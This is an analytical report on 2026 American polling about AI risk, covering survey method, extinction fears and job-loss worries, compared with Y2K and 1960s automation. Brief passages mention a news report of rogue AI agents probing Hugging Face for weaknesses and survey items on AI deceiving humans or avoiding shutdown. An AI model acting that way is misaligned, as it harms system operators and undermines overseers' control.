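# American public opinion on AI risk, compared with Y2K and earlier technology scares

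## How opinion on a technology risk is measured, and how Americans' view of AI soured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people normally do, such as writing text, creating pictures and making decisions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% of American adults used AI chatbots like ChatGPT by February 2026. In the survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. Americans tell pollsters that they worry about jobs, privacy, children, electricity bills and human survival.

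Before AI, Americans feared automation in the 1960s, genetic engineering and nuclear power in the 1970s, and Y2K at the end of the 1990s. Y2K was a fault in software that stored years as two digits and could read 2000 as 1900. People often call such episodes technology panics, a label that tends to prejudge whether the danger was real. Pollsters questioned the public during these earlier scares too, so today's fears can be compared with older ones whose outcomes are known. But the polls used different samples and questions, and changing the question alone can shift a result by 30 points or more.

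### Who answers

In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from nearly the whole population. Quinnipiac University does this by dialling random telephone numbers. Pew recruits people at random into a standing panel and then surveys them mostly online.

Random selection lets pollsters calculate a margin of error. For an answer near 50% in a simple random sample of n people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). Gallup (1999) polled 1,010 adults about Y2K. The formula gives a margin of 3.1 percentage points for a sample that size, and Gallup reported 3. If Gallup had repeated the poll many times that week, about 95% of the results would have been within 3 points of the figure for all adults.

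Real samples are less even than the formula assumes, because some kinds of people answer less often than others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some replies for more than one person and others for less. AP-NORC (2026), the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, weights by age, gender, region, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting makes estimates less precise, and statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of results from the University of Pennsylvania, gives a design effect of 1.67 for 1,320 respondents. That makes the survey about as precise as a simple random sample of 790, with a margin of 3.5 points instead of 2.7. Only 213 of the respondents were under 30, so a figure for that group alone could be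 off by nearly 9 points. This matters below, where young adults are of particular interest.

An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers who answer online surveys, and the pollster matches or weights them to resemble the population. CBS News/YouGov (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults online in May 2026 and weighted them by gender, age, race and education. Pollsters usually report a margin of error for such polls. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from an advocacy group, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, gives 4.2% for 1,007 likely voters surveyed through web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. The calculation treats the volunteers as a random sample. Because the topic is computers, people who join web panels could plausibly feel differently about AI from people of the same age, race and education who don't, and the margin of error would not reflect that difference.

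### What the pollster asks

The choice of question often affects a poll's results more than the choice of sample. A closed question names the subject and offers fixed answers, while an open question lets respondents raise a subject in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from the 2008 presidential election, in which Pew asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. When the economy was on a list of five issues, 58% chose it. Without a list, 35% named it, and 43% gave an answer that was not among the five.

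Gallup ran a similar comparison in its poll of 16–19 December 1999. It asked half the sample an open question about what precautions they planned against Y2K, and 1% mentioned avoiding air travel. It read the other half a list of precautions, and 51% said they would avoid flying. The gap was smaller for stocking up on food, which 20% mentioned unprompted, while 42% said they would stock up on food and water when it was read to them. Both questions named Y2K, so even the open one gave people the subject, but most of those who said they would avoid flying probably still got the idea from the list.

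Answers to two closed questions on the same subject can differ just as much. In that December poll Gallup also asked whether computer mistakes would cause "major problems, minor problems, or no problems at all". Seven per cent said major, 70% minor and 21% none. On 28 December Gallup asked 622 adults how likely major problems were in the United States, on a four-step scale from very likely to very unlikely. According to Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate*, 7% answered "very likely" and 30% "somewhat likely", a total of 37%.

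With margins of 3 and 4 points, sampling error cannot account for a gap of 30. The different questions could explain it even if the public grew no more worried over Christmas. Someone who sees perhaps one chance in three of serious trouble would choose "minor" when offered major, minor or no problems, because minor problems are the most likely outcome. Asked only about major problems, the same person cannot answer "probably just minor ones" and may well settle on "somewhat likely". Strictly, that phrase ought to mean better than even, but people seem to use it more loosely. The 28 December wording was also broader, since it counted problems that were a "direct or indirect result" of the fault. So the 7% is the share who thought major trouble the most likely outcome, and the 37% is closer to the share who took it seriously as a possibility.

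Gallup asked the two questions of different people, so this comparison is partly a reconstruction. But a similar gap appears within the 16–19 December poll, where neither the date nor the sample can explain it. In that poll, 9% expected Y2K to do serious or catastrophic damage to the economy, while 34% thought it likely that banking or accounting systems would fail.

Polls on AI differ in the same way. In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked adults how concerned they were about AI, and 80% said very or somewhat. In June Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, and 52% chose "more concerned". The two results are compatible because Pew's 52% leaves out the 37% who felt equally excited and concerned.

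All these questions measure concern, meaning what people say once a pollster has raised the subject. They don't measure salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it weighs in a person's priorities or vote. The two can differ widely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

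### The general mood, 2021 to 2026

Pew's series is the longest used here. The table shows the percentage of adults who said they were more concerned than excited about AI, as reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
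| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Among adults as a whole, concern jumped by 14 points between mid-December 2022 and the beginning of August 2023, then levelled off. The 2021 question was worded slightly differently (Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do), but the 2022 question already had its present form and produced nearly the same result as in 2021, so the wording does not explain the jump. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, and most Americans first heard of it during the months when concern rose. Polling cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the rise, though it is hard to think of a more likely cause. The share of adults who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 10% in 2023 and 9% in 2026.

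In Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, by contrast, the share of adults who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Gallup describes this as a cooling, which is fair for the latest year, but the 2026 figure is no worse than the 2023 figure.

Quinnipiac University recorded the steepest recent change. Its polls ask whether AI will do more good than harm, or more harm than good, in people's day-to-day lives. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 44% expected more harm (1,562 adults, 3 to 7 April 2025, margin of error 2.5 points). In the 2026 poll of the same title, 55% did (1,397 adults, 19 to 23 March 2026, margin of error 3.3 points). The 11-point rise is more than twice the margin of error on the difference between two such polls. In the 2026 poll's trend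 table, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%. In net terms, the rise came more from people forming an opinion than from optimists changing their minds.

Opinion seems to have changed little since March. Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, found that 53% expected more harm, a change from March within the margin of error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years in February and March 2026, and 39% in June and July. Annenberg's evidence of stability is unusually good because it interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times, and their answers showed no significant shift.

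Much of the gap between Gallup's 39% and Quinnipiac's 55% is probably because Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose, and Quinnipiac does not. Pollsters get similar results when their questions are nearly the same. On the long-run effect of AI, Pew found 40% negative and 16% positive in February 2026, and Annenberg found 42% and 17% in its survey of February and March.

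Answers can lean positive when the question puts AI in a more favorable setting. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. But people will agree with many of the statements in a survey. In the same one, 70% agreed that such uses would have harmful unintended outcomes and 52% that they would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

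### The young turn against AI

Pew's overall figures levelled off, but concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while excitement fell from 19% to 11%. Gallup asked a different question and found the same shift. The share of adults aged 18 to 29 who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 47% of Generation Z (adults born from 1997 on) expected AI to do more good than harm, and 42% expected more harm. Eleven months later, 36% expected more good and 55% more harm.

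Three pollsters asking different questions all found young adults growing more negative about AI, so that change is about as well supported as any in these data. It is less clear whether the change is limited to the young. McClain and Park report that concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, which kept Pew's total flat. The other pollsters did not find concern easing among older adults over the past year. Gallup reports more negative views in every age group, and in Quinnipiac's polls Generation X, born from 1965 to 1980, moved from 42% to 57%, an even larger shift than Generation Z's. These subgroups are too small to support firm conclusions about the decline in middle age.

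Much of the past year's souring in the Quinnipiac polls came from better-off Americans. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 37% in 2025 to 55% in 2026 among households earning $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and from 30% to 41% among those earning more than $200,000. Households earning less than $50,000 were already pessimistic, and their share barely changed, from 59% to 60%.

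### Frequent users are less negative

People who use AI a lot think better of it than others do. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 17% of those who used AI tools very often expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 33% of those who used them sometimes and 57% of those who never did. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 29% of heavy users, 40% of light users and 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. This gap remains after allowing for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Having heard a lot about AI made no such difference. In Annenberg's spring survey, though, light users (47%) were about as negative as non-users (46%), and only heavy users (34%) were less so.

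These figures don't establish that Americans will warm to AI as they get used to it, because people who dislike AI have a reason to avoid it. If anything, the trend over time points the other way. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, and the youngest of them have soured on AI fast. Among the roughly one in eight adults who told Quinnipiac they knew "a great deal" about AI, the share expecting more harm than good rose from 31% in April 2025 to 54% in March 2026, a large change even for a small group.

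### Harm of what kind?

These general questions don't show which harm or which technology a person has in mind. For *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues asked the respondents to Pew's February survey what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten said chatbots or named a brand. Another 8% said robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, and 7% said images and videos. A pollster therefore counts someone who pictures a homework helper and someone who pictures a killer robot as holding the same opinion if both say that AI will do more harm than good.

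Answers change sharply when pollsters ask about a specific field. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in education by 64% to 27%, but split almost evenly on health care, 45% to 43%. Annenberg asked about 13 areas across its two surveys. In medical research, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one, while for personal privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive impact and 69% a negative one. Heavy users' more favorable view of AI did not extend to privacy, where 69% of them expected it to do damage, as did 68% of people who never used it.

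## Polls on whether AI threatens human survival

In September 2026, several pollsters asked Americans whether AI might destroy humanity or escape human control, just after people who build AI had raised the subject. According to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had resigned, accused the company of "gambling with our lives" and claimed that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the call.

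There were also warnings about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A rogue agent is one that does things its operators did not intend. In mid-September The Express Tribune reported that rogue OpenAI agents had looked for weaknesses in Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack. The paper's article on public opinion, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), notes that President Trump dismissed the talk of extinction. He argued that a slowdown would give China an advantage.

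So Americans who followed the news that month had heard that AI might kill them, and had heard it from people who sell AI.

### The September results

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September, within days of Amodei's essay. It asked them how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune, 17% called this "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Landymore reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% or so gave no estimate.

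The top answer is hard to interpret because "almost certain" describes the chance of an event, while "significant" and "moderate" describe the size of a risk. Some of the 17% may think AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and others only that it almost certainly could. *Politico*'s margin of error, 2.2 points, is also a little low. It is what the formula gives for a simple random sample of 2,064 people, with no allowance for weighting. AP-NORC surveyed slightly more people that month and reported a margin of 2.9 points.

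The highest figure comes from a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, in which 73% of adults said they were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Because the question said "could potentially threaten", respondents only had to be uneasy about the possibility of a threat to count as concerned.

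An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from a probability panel, conducted on 24–28 September, asked about control of AI instead of survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This is weak evidence of fear, because someone who sees almost no danger of losing control of AI can still call keeping it very important, and about as many people gave the same answer about protecting the country's workers.

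### People using AI, or AI acting alone

The question behind Quinnipiac's 73% covered any way AI might threaten human survival, including a person using AI to design a weapon, so the figure is not the share of Americans who fear a machine uprising. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% had no opinion.

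At most 45% of the people concerned about survival were worried mainly about AI acting alone, and that assumes everyone in the 33% was also in the 73%. The rest worried more about people or had no view on which was worse.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse, but the question measured only how many people lean each way, not how strongly. Someone who finds misuse slightly more worrying counts the same as someone who finds rogue agents absurd. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll published on 18 September 2026, suggests that many people hold both fears. Most Americans in that poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though this was not the most common worry about AI models.

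Misuse may be easier to imagine than AI acting alone, because everyone knows of people who have used a technology to hurt others, while many people know of AI acting alone mainly from films. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders, brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". Theusch said that people relate to that and that it was unclear where AI would end up. Theusch's main worry was losing work to self-driving trucks.

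### Has the fear grown?

The September headlines suggested that the public had recently become frightened of AI. Checking that requires polls that asked the same question at different dates, and Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run trends, notes that such data on AI is rare.

A 2023 poll for the advocacy group AIPI found that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. In 2026 Quinnipiac asked all adults a similar question, about concern rather than belief, and the result was 73%. The comparison is rough, and the differences between the polls could mask a change of several points. But if the share of Americans who accept that AI might threaten humanity had risen sharply, the 2026 figure should have been higher.

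YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel, has repeated a more demanding question about how concerned people are about AI causing the end of the human race on Earth. YouGov (2025) reports that 37% were very or somewhat concerned in March 2025 and 43% in June, when it surveyed 1,112 adult citizens with a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll was about the same size, the 6-point rise only just exceeds the margin of error on the difference, which is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points.

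Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose among liberals but not conservatives. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults and moderates did not change their minds, the liberal shift would raise the national figure by about 5 points. Concern therefore probably rose on this measure, but by much less than the gap between YouGov's 43% in 2025 and Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026, most of which comes from question wording.

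The most likely explanation for the shift among liberals is that AI became associated with Trump, who has promoted it and played down its dangers. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found a matching reversal in confidence that AI will act in the public interest. From late 2024 to August 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure hardly changed. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll taken with *The Economist* on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

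Party matters less when the question is about outright destruction. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The 17% who chose "almost certain" were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters.

The events of September seem to have changed general opinion very little. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about AI's harm and good in daily life were about the same in September as in March. No pollster cited here asked an identical question about human survival just before and just after Amodei's essay, so fear of extinction could have jumped briefly without the polls recording it.

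### From 73% to 16%

Two more YouGov surveys show how much the results depend on the question. In August 2025, YouGov asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. The table lists both surveys with the other polls.

| Poll | Date | Sample | What it asked | Result |
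| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| *Politico* | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate; 37% significant or almost certain |
| YouGov | 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | Concern about AI causing the end of the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
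| YouGov | 18 February–1 March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Up to three most likely causes of human extinction | 16% chose robots or AI |

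Some of the spread is due to dates and samples, but differences between the questions can explain most of it. Threatening human survival is less extreme than ending the human race, and people can worry about an outcome they think is unlikely. A parent may be very concerned about a 2% chance of losing a child. So the 27% who think extinction is likely and the 73% who are concerned about survival don't contradict each other, and neither figure can be used in place of the other.

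The 16% figure comes from a different question, which gave respondents three choices for the likeliest causes of human extinction. More people chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), pandemics (26%) and meteors (22%) than AI. Someone who thought AI a serious danger, but less serious than three of the others, would have left it out. Democrats were less likely than Republicans to choose AI (12% against 18%), perhaps because 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change. Respondents also didn't have to think extinction was likely to choose AI, since a person who expects humanity to last a million years could still name the three likeliest ways for it to end.

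In the same poll, 3% chose a zombie apocalypse and 2% an alien invasion. Some people in any online survey are joking or clicking without reading. They are too few to explain 16%, let alone 73%, but they may account for a few percentage points of the support for an extreme answer.

### The case that people mean it

The best evidence that people really believe AI threatens human survival comes from those who know more about AI. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. It scored respondents on their knowledge of current AI capabilities and asked whether the "potential extinction of humanity" was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, meaning systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Among the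 highest scorers, who made up about a quarter of the sample, 79% called it a good reason, compared with 65% of the middle group and 48% of the lowest scorers.

The high scorers were more likely than the low scorers to think extinction a good reason to hold back. This suggests that the question wasn't putting the idea into people's heads, because the least informed would probably have been the easiest to lead. The high scorers also distinguished between dangers, with 79% thinking extinction a good reason to hold back, compared with 66% for the transformation of human society and values. Among the low scorers, the figure for every danger on the list was between 48% and 52%, as it might be if they had no particular opinion about any of them.

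This evidence is flawed because the knowledge test included questions on whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can already act to avoid being shut down, with yes scored as correct for both. People who believe AI has these alarming abilities therefore scored higher on those questions, and they would probably also worry more about extinction. Those who described themselves as advanced or expert, used AI often, or worked in technology tended to answer more like the low scorers. The survey therefore links fear to a particular kind of knowledge, which may be the relevant kind, but it does not show that expertise in general makes people afraid.

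Sixty percent of Trump voters told *Politico* that the risk was at least moderate, even though Trump had dismissed the danger. This is better evidence that these respondents hold views of their own, since people without a view often adopt their party's.

Respondents also had grounds for their answers. About half of those in the *Politico* poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products look more powerful. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But a warning is more convincing when it goes against the interests of the person giving it, and most people have no better way to judge a technical question than to ask who is worried and why.

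When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the world, without naming AI, 41% of respondents were concerned and 45% were not. That is close to the 43% who were concerned about AI by name in June 2025. The similar figures suggest that naming AI does not by itself create the fear, though the comparison is limited because "a technology" also covers nuclear weapons, the most common choice in the extinction poll.

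### The case that the question supplies the idea

Gallup's Y2K question about avoiding air travel showed how much prompting can change people's answers. None of these polls includes a comparable experiment on AI and extinction. A pollster could run one cheaply by asking half the sample what they think AI will do to the world and the other half whether it will threaten human survival. The nearest substitute is Pew's open question about what technology AI brings to mind. Few people said robots or science fiction, but someone who fears extinction might still think of ChatGPT first.

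Only about 2% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll had no opinion on whether future AI might threaten human survival, which is suspiciously low for a question that divides people who have studied it for decades. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose between misuse and autonomous agents, the share with no opinion rose to 12%. The 2% figure may be partly due to the method. In its July poll, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) used live interviewers on the telephone, and people talking to an interviewer may prefer giving some answer to admitting they have none. The share who took no position was higher in the online polls, at about 15% for *Politico* and 14% for YouGov's question about technology.

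The wording of the Bryson Gillette survey was much more leading. Before the questions about superhuman AI, respondents were told that many AI researchers thought the final step could take months or even weeks, and that "critics warn of extreme risks". 66% then called extinction a good reason not to build such systems, but 61% said the same about the transformation of human society and values, a far milder prospect. Another 23% called extinction a bad reason not to build them. Some of these people presumably thought extinction too unlikely to matter, but others may have misread the scale and meant that extinction would be bad. Half of the sample also thought it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", a condition that itself makes harm sound likely.

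The strongest reason to doubt that most people firmly believe AI threatens human survival is that their other answers don't fit that belief. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April, 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot, as human extinction would. When asked to tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". Landymore's headline in September described the majority of Americans as "terrified", but none of the polls measured that.

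The same YouGov survey asked how AI compares with professionals now and how it will compare in ten years, and the answers hardly differed. 12% said AI is better at running a business today, and 14% said it will be in ten years. The figures were 26% and 28% for scientific research, and 34% and 37% for creating software. People who expect so little progress in ten years have not worked out how AI might overpower humanity in that time, although they may well fear how other people will use it.

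### How firmly people hold the belief

The lack of a time frame may explain why some of these answers seem to conflict. Quinnipiac asked about "future AI systems" without setting a date, and *Politico* asked whether AI could eventually destroy humanity. A respondent could think that AI might end civilisation in 2150 and still expect it to have little effect on their own life. In the Bryson Gillette survey, respondents expected superhuman AI to take much longer than AI that matches human experts, and few thought that matching experts would quickly lead to superhuman AI. Asking for the chance of extinction within 10, 30 and 100 years would show how much of the concern is about respondents' own lifetimes.

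Between a sixth and a quarter of Americans probably believe that AI is likely to end humanity, or something close to that. This estimate is based on the 17% who told *Politico* it was almost certain and the 27% who told *The Argument* it was likely, minus a few points for careless answers and loose readings of "almost certain". A much larger group, perhaps another 40% or more, accepts the possibility when a pollster raises it. They already knew the idea from warnings and films, but few seem to have connected it to anything else they expect.

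Even the firmer believers mostly don't treat the risk as urgent. Jain found that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. A danger stays theoretical, Jain argues, until people see its effects in their own lives, and opinion can then change very fast. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular but did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court had done it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, feared that for AI the equivalent event would be a crisis.

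## Fear of job losses, in the 1960s and now

Far more Americans expect AI to reduce jobs than to cause human extinction, which is harder to picture. In March 2026, 70% of adults told Quinnipiac University that advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of job opportunities for people, up from 56% in April 2025. Only 7% expected an increase.

Americans had much the same fear about automation in the early 1960s. Unemployment reached 7.1% in May 1961. By February 1966 it had fallen to 3.8%, and a national commission had concluded that faster automation did not cause the earlier high rate. Some economists still cite the episode when people predict that technology will destroy jobs. Whether it should reassure anyone about AI depends on why the earlier fear was wrong.

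### What Americans expect AI to do to jobs

Other pollsters also find that large majorities expect job losses. In 2026, 79% told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. McClain and Park report that 71% told Pew they expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's figure is higher even though it covers a shorter period, but Pew let people answer "not sure" and 14% did, which may explain much of the difference. A February poll by YouGov (2026) found 63% expecting fewer jobs, with no significant change since September 2025, so it is less clear how fast the fear has grown.

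Young adults used to be less pessimistic about jobs than people in mid-career, but they have caught up. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, compared with 74% of those aged 30 to 49. Gallup's figure for adults under 30 rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Only Quinnipiac found the youngest adults much more pessimistic than the generation before them, with 81% of Generation Z expecting fewer opportunities, compared with 71% of millennials.

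Fewer people fear for their own jobs, though that fear is rising too. Among employed adults in the Quinnipiac poll, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025. The 2026 sample of 800 workers has a margin of error of 4.3 points. If the earlier sample was about as large, the margin on the difference is about 6 points, so the rise is probably real. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a similar change in Gallup's survey of workers, where 27% worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points in a year. Gallup's figure was 15% in 2021 and 22% in 2023, according to Marketplace (2023).

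This fear doesn't seem to depend on thinking that AI is better than people. Americans rated AI as worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026. An employer may still replace a worker with software that does the job worse, if the software is cheap enough.

Americans as a group expect AI to bring faster economic growth but not more jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an online survey of more than 7,300 adults, which the news site Axios and the polling firm CivicScience ran in October. Positive answers exceeded negative ones by 10 points on whether AI would bring faster economic growth, but negative answers led by 30 points on whether it would create more jobs. Berkowitz interprets this as a gap between what people think AI will do collectively and what it will do to individuals, but both questions are about the whole economy.

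Americans also doubt that the gains will be widely shared. In a YouGov (2026) poll on 9–11 May, 64% thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone. Because the question said "everyone", someone who expected AI to help nine people in ten could have given the same answer. *AI at Work* (2026), published by the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, used a question without that problem. The polling firm Ipsos asked 1,533 adults in the workforce in June who would benefit from widespread use of AI at work. Of these, 51% said business owners and executives would get all or most of the benefit, and 6% said workers would.

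### Whether the government has a plan

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) is a set of slides from a firm that tests which political messages help Democrats. In its online survey of 6,594 people on 11 March, 79% were concerned about "the government not having a plan" to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. The question was worded as if AI would cause job losses and the government had no plan for them. A day earlier, the firm asked 2,716 people whether they trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who said AI would not cause widespread job losses, and 26% did while 67% did not.

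ITIF, a think tank that favors faster adoption of technology, calls the survey a campaign tool in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). Its best example is a question that made respondents choose between helping workers, even if this limited technology companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. The 58% who chose helping workers might well have wanted growth in technology too. ITIF also objects that Blue Rose primed people with talk of a rigged economy before measuring their views. But the slides show that Blue Rose asked whether America was rigged in a separate survey the previous December, and offered "mostly fair for everyone" as the alternative.

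Mentioning AI seems to add to people's worry about losing jobs. When Blue Rose asked respondents about themselves or a relative losing a job in the next year, 52% were concerned. When it asked about losing a job because of AI in that time, 56% were. The first question already covers job losses caused by AI, so the second figure should be lower. Naming a cause probably makes the loss easier to imagine. The effect is only 4 points, so it can't account for most of the fear.

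### Why people fear more for the country than for themselves

The share of people who are worried falls as the question moves closer to the respondent.

| Whose jobs | Poll | Date | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US jobs over 20 years | McClain and Park | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | 71% expect fewer |
| People's job opportunities | Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 adults | 70% expect a decrease |
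| Respondent's or a relative's job in the next year | Blue Rose Research | 11 March 2026 | 6,594 people online | 56% concerned |
| Jobs the respondent and family depend on | YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | Adults | 51% very or somewhat worried |
| Respondent's own job | Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March 2026 | 800 employed adults | 30% very or somewhat concerned |

This pattern could arise without anyone being mistaken. Suppose AI were certain to eliminate one job in ten. Everyone could correctly predict fewer jobs, while nine workers in ten correctly predicted that they would keep theirs. Answers to questions about family should fall in between, because a household with two earners has two jobs to lose. If each job independently had a 10% chance of being eliminated, the household would have a 19% chance of losing at least one.

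People can also fear for jobs they don't yet have. Generation Z was the most pessimistic group about job opportunities, but only 26% of its employed members were concerned about their own jobs becoming obsolete, and 53% were not concerned at all. The subgroup is small, but the answers would make sense if many young workers don't plan to keep their current jobs and worry about the ones they hope to get next. In the Blue Rose survey, 79% were concerned that AI would mean fewer opportunities for young people entering the workforce.

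Blue-collar workers may think AI will take other people's jobs first. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of them expected fewer opportunities, but 60% were not at all concerned about their own work, compared with 41% of white-collar workers. Polls of employed people also leave out anyone who has already lost a job. Groundwork Collaborative found that 41% of unemployed workers thought AI was having a negative effect on their line of work, compared with 27% of those with jobs.

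Still, some of the gap is probably optimism about oneself. In another YouGov poll, taken from 29 May to 1 June 2026, 41% expected AI's effects on the economy to be mostly or entirely negative and 17% mostly or entirely positive. People were almost evenly split on AI's impact on their own lives, with 35% expecting it to be negative and 37% positive. YouGov has found on many other subjects too that Americans rate their own lives better than other Americans' lives.

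The gap also predates the recent surge in AI. The Aspen Institute cites an earlier Pew finding that 82% of adults expected robots and computers to do much of today's human work by 2050, while 37% of workers expected this for their own type of work. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) found that a majority of people surveyed in the United States and Germany saw automation and digital technology as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. When the researchers gave a randomly chosen group scientific information about the likely effects, the group's concern fell, though the response depended on prior beliefs. So at least some of the fear before ChatGPT was not firmly held, though it may be firmer now that people have used the technology.

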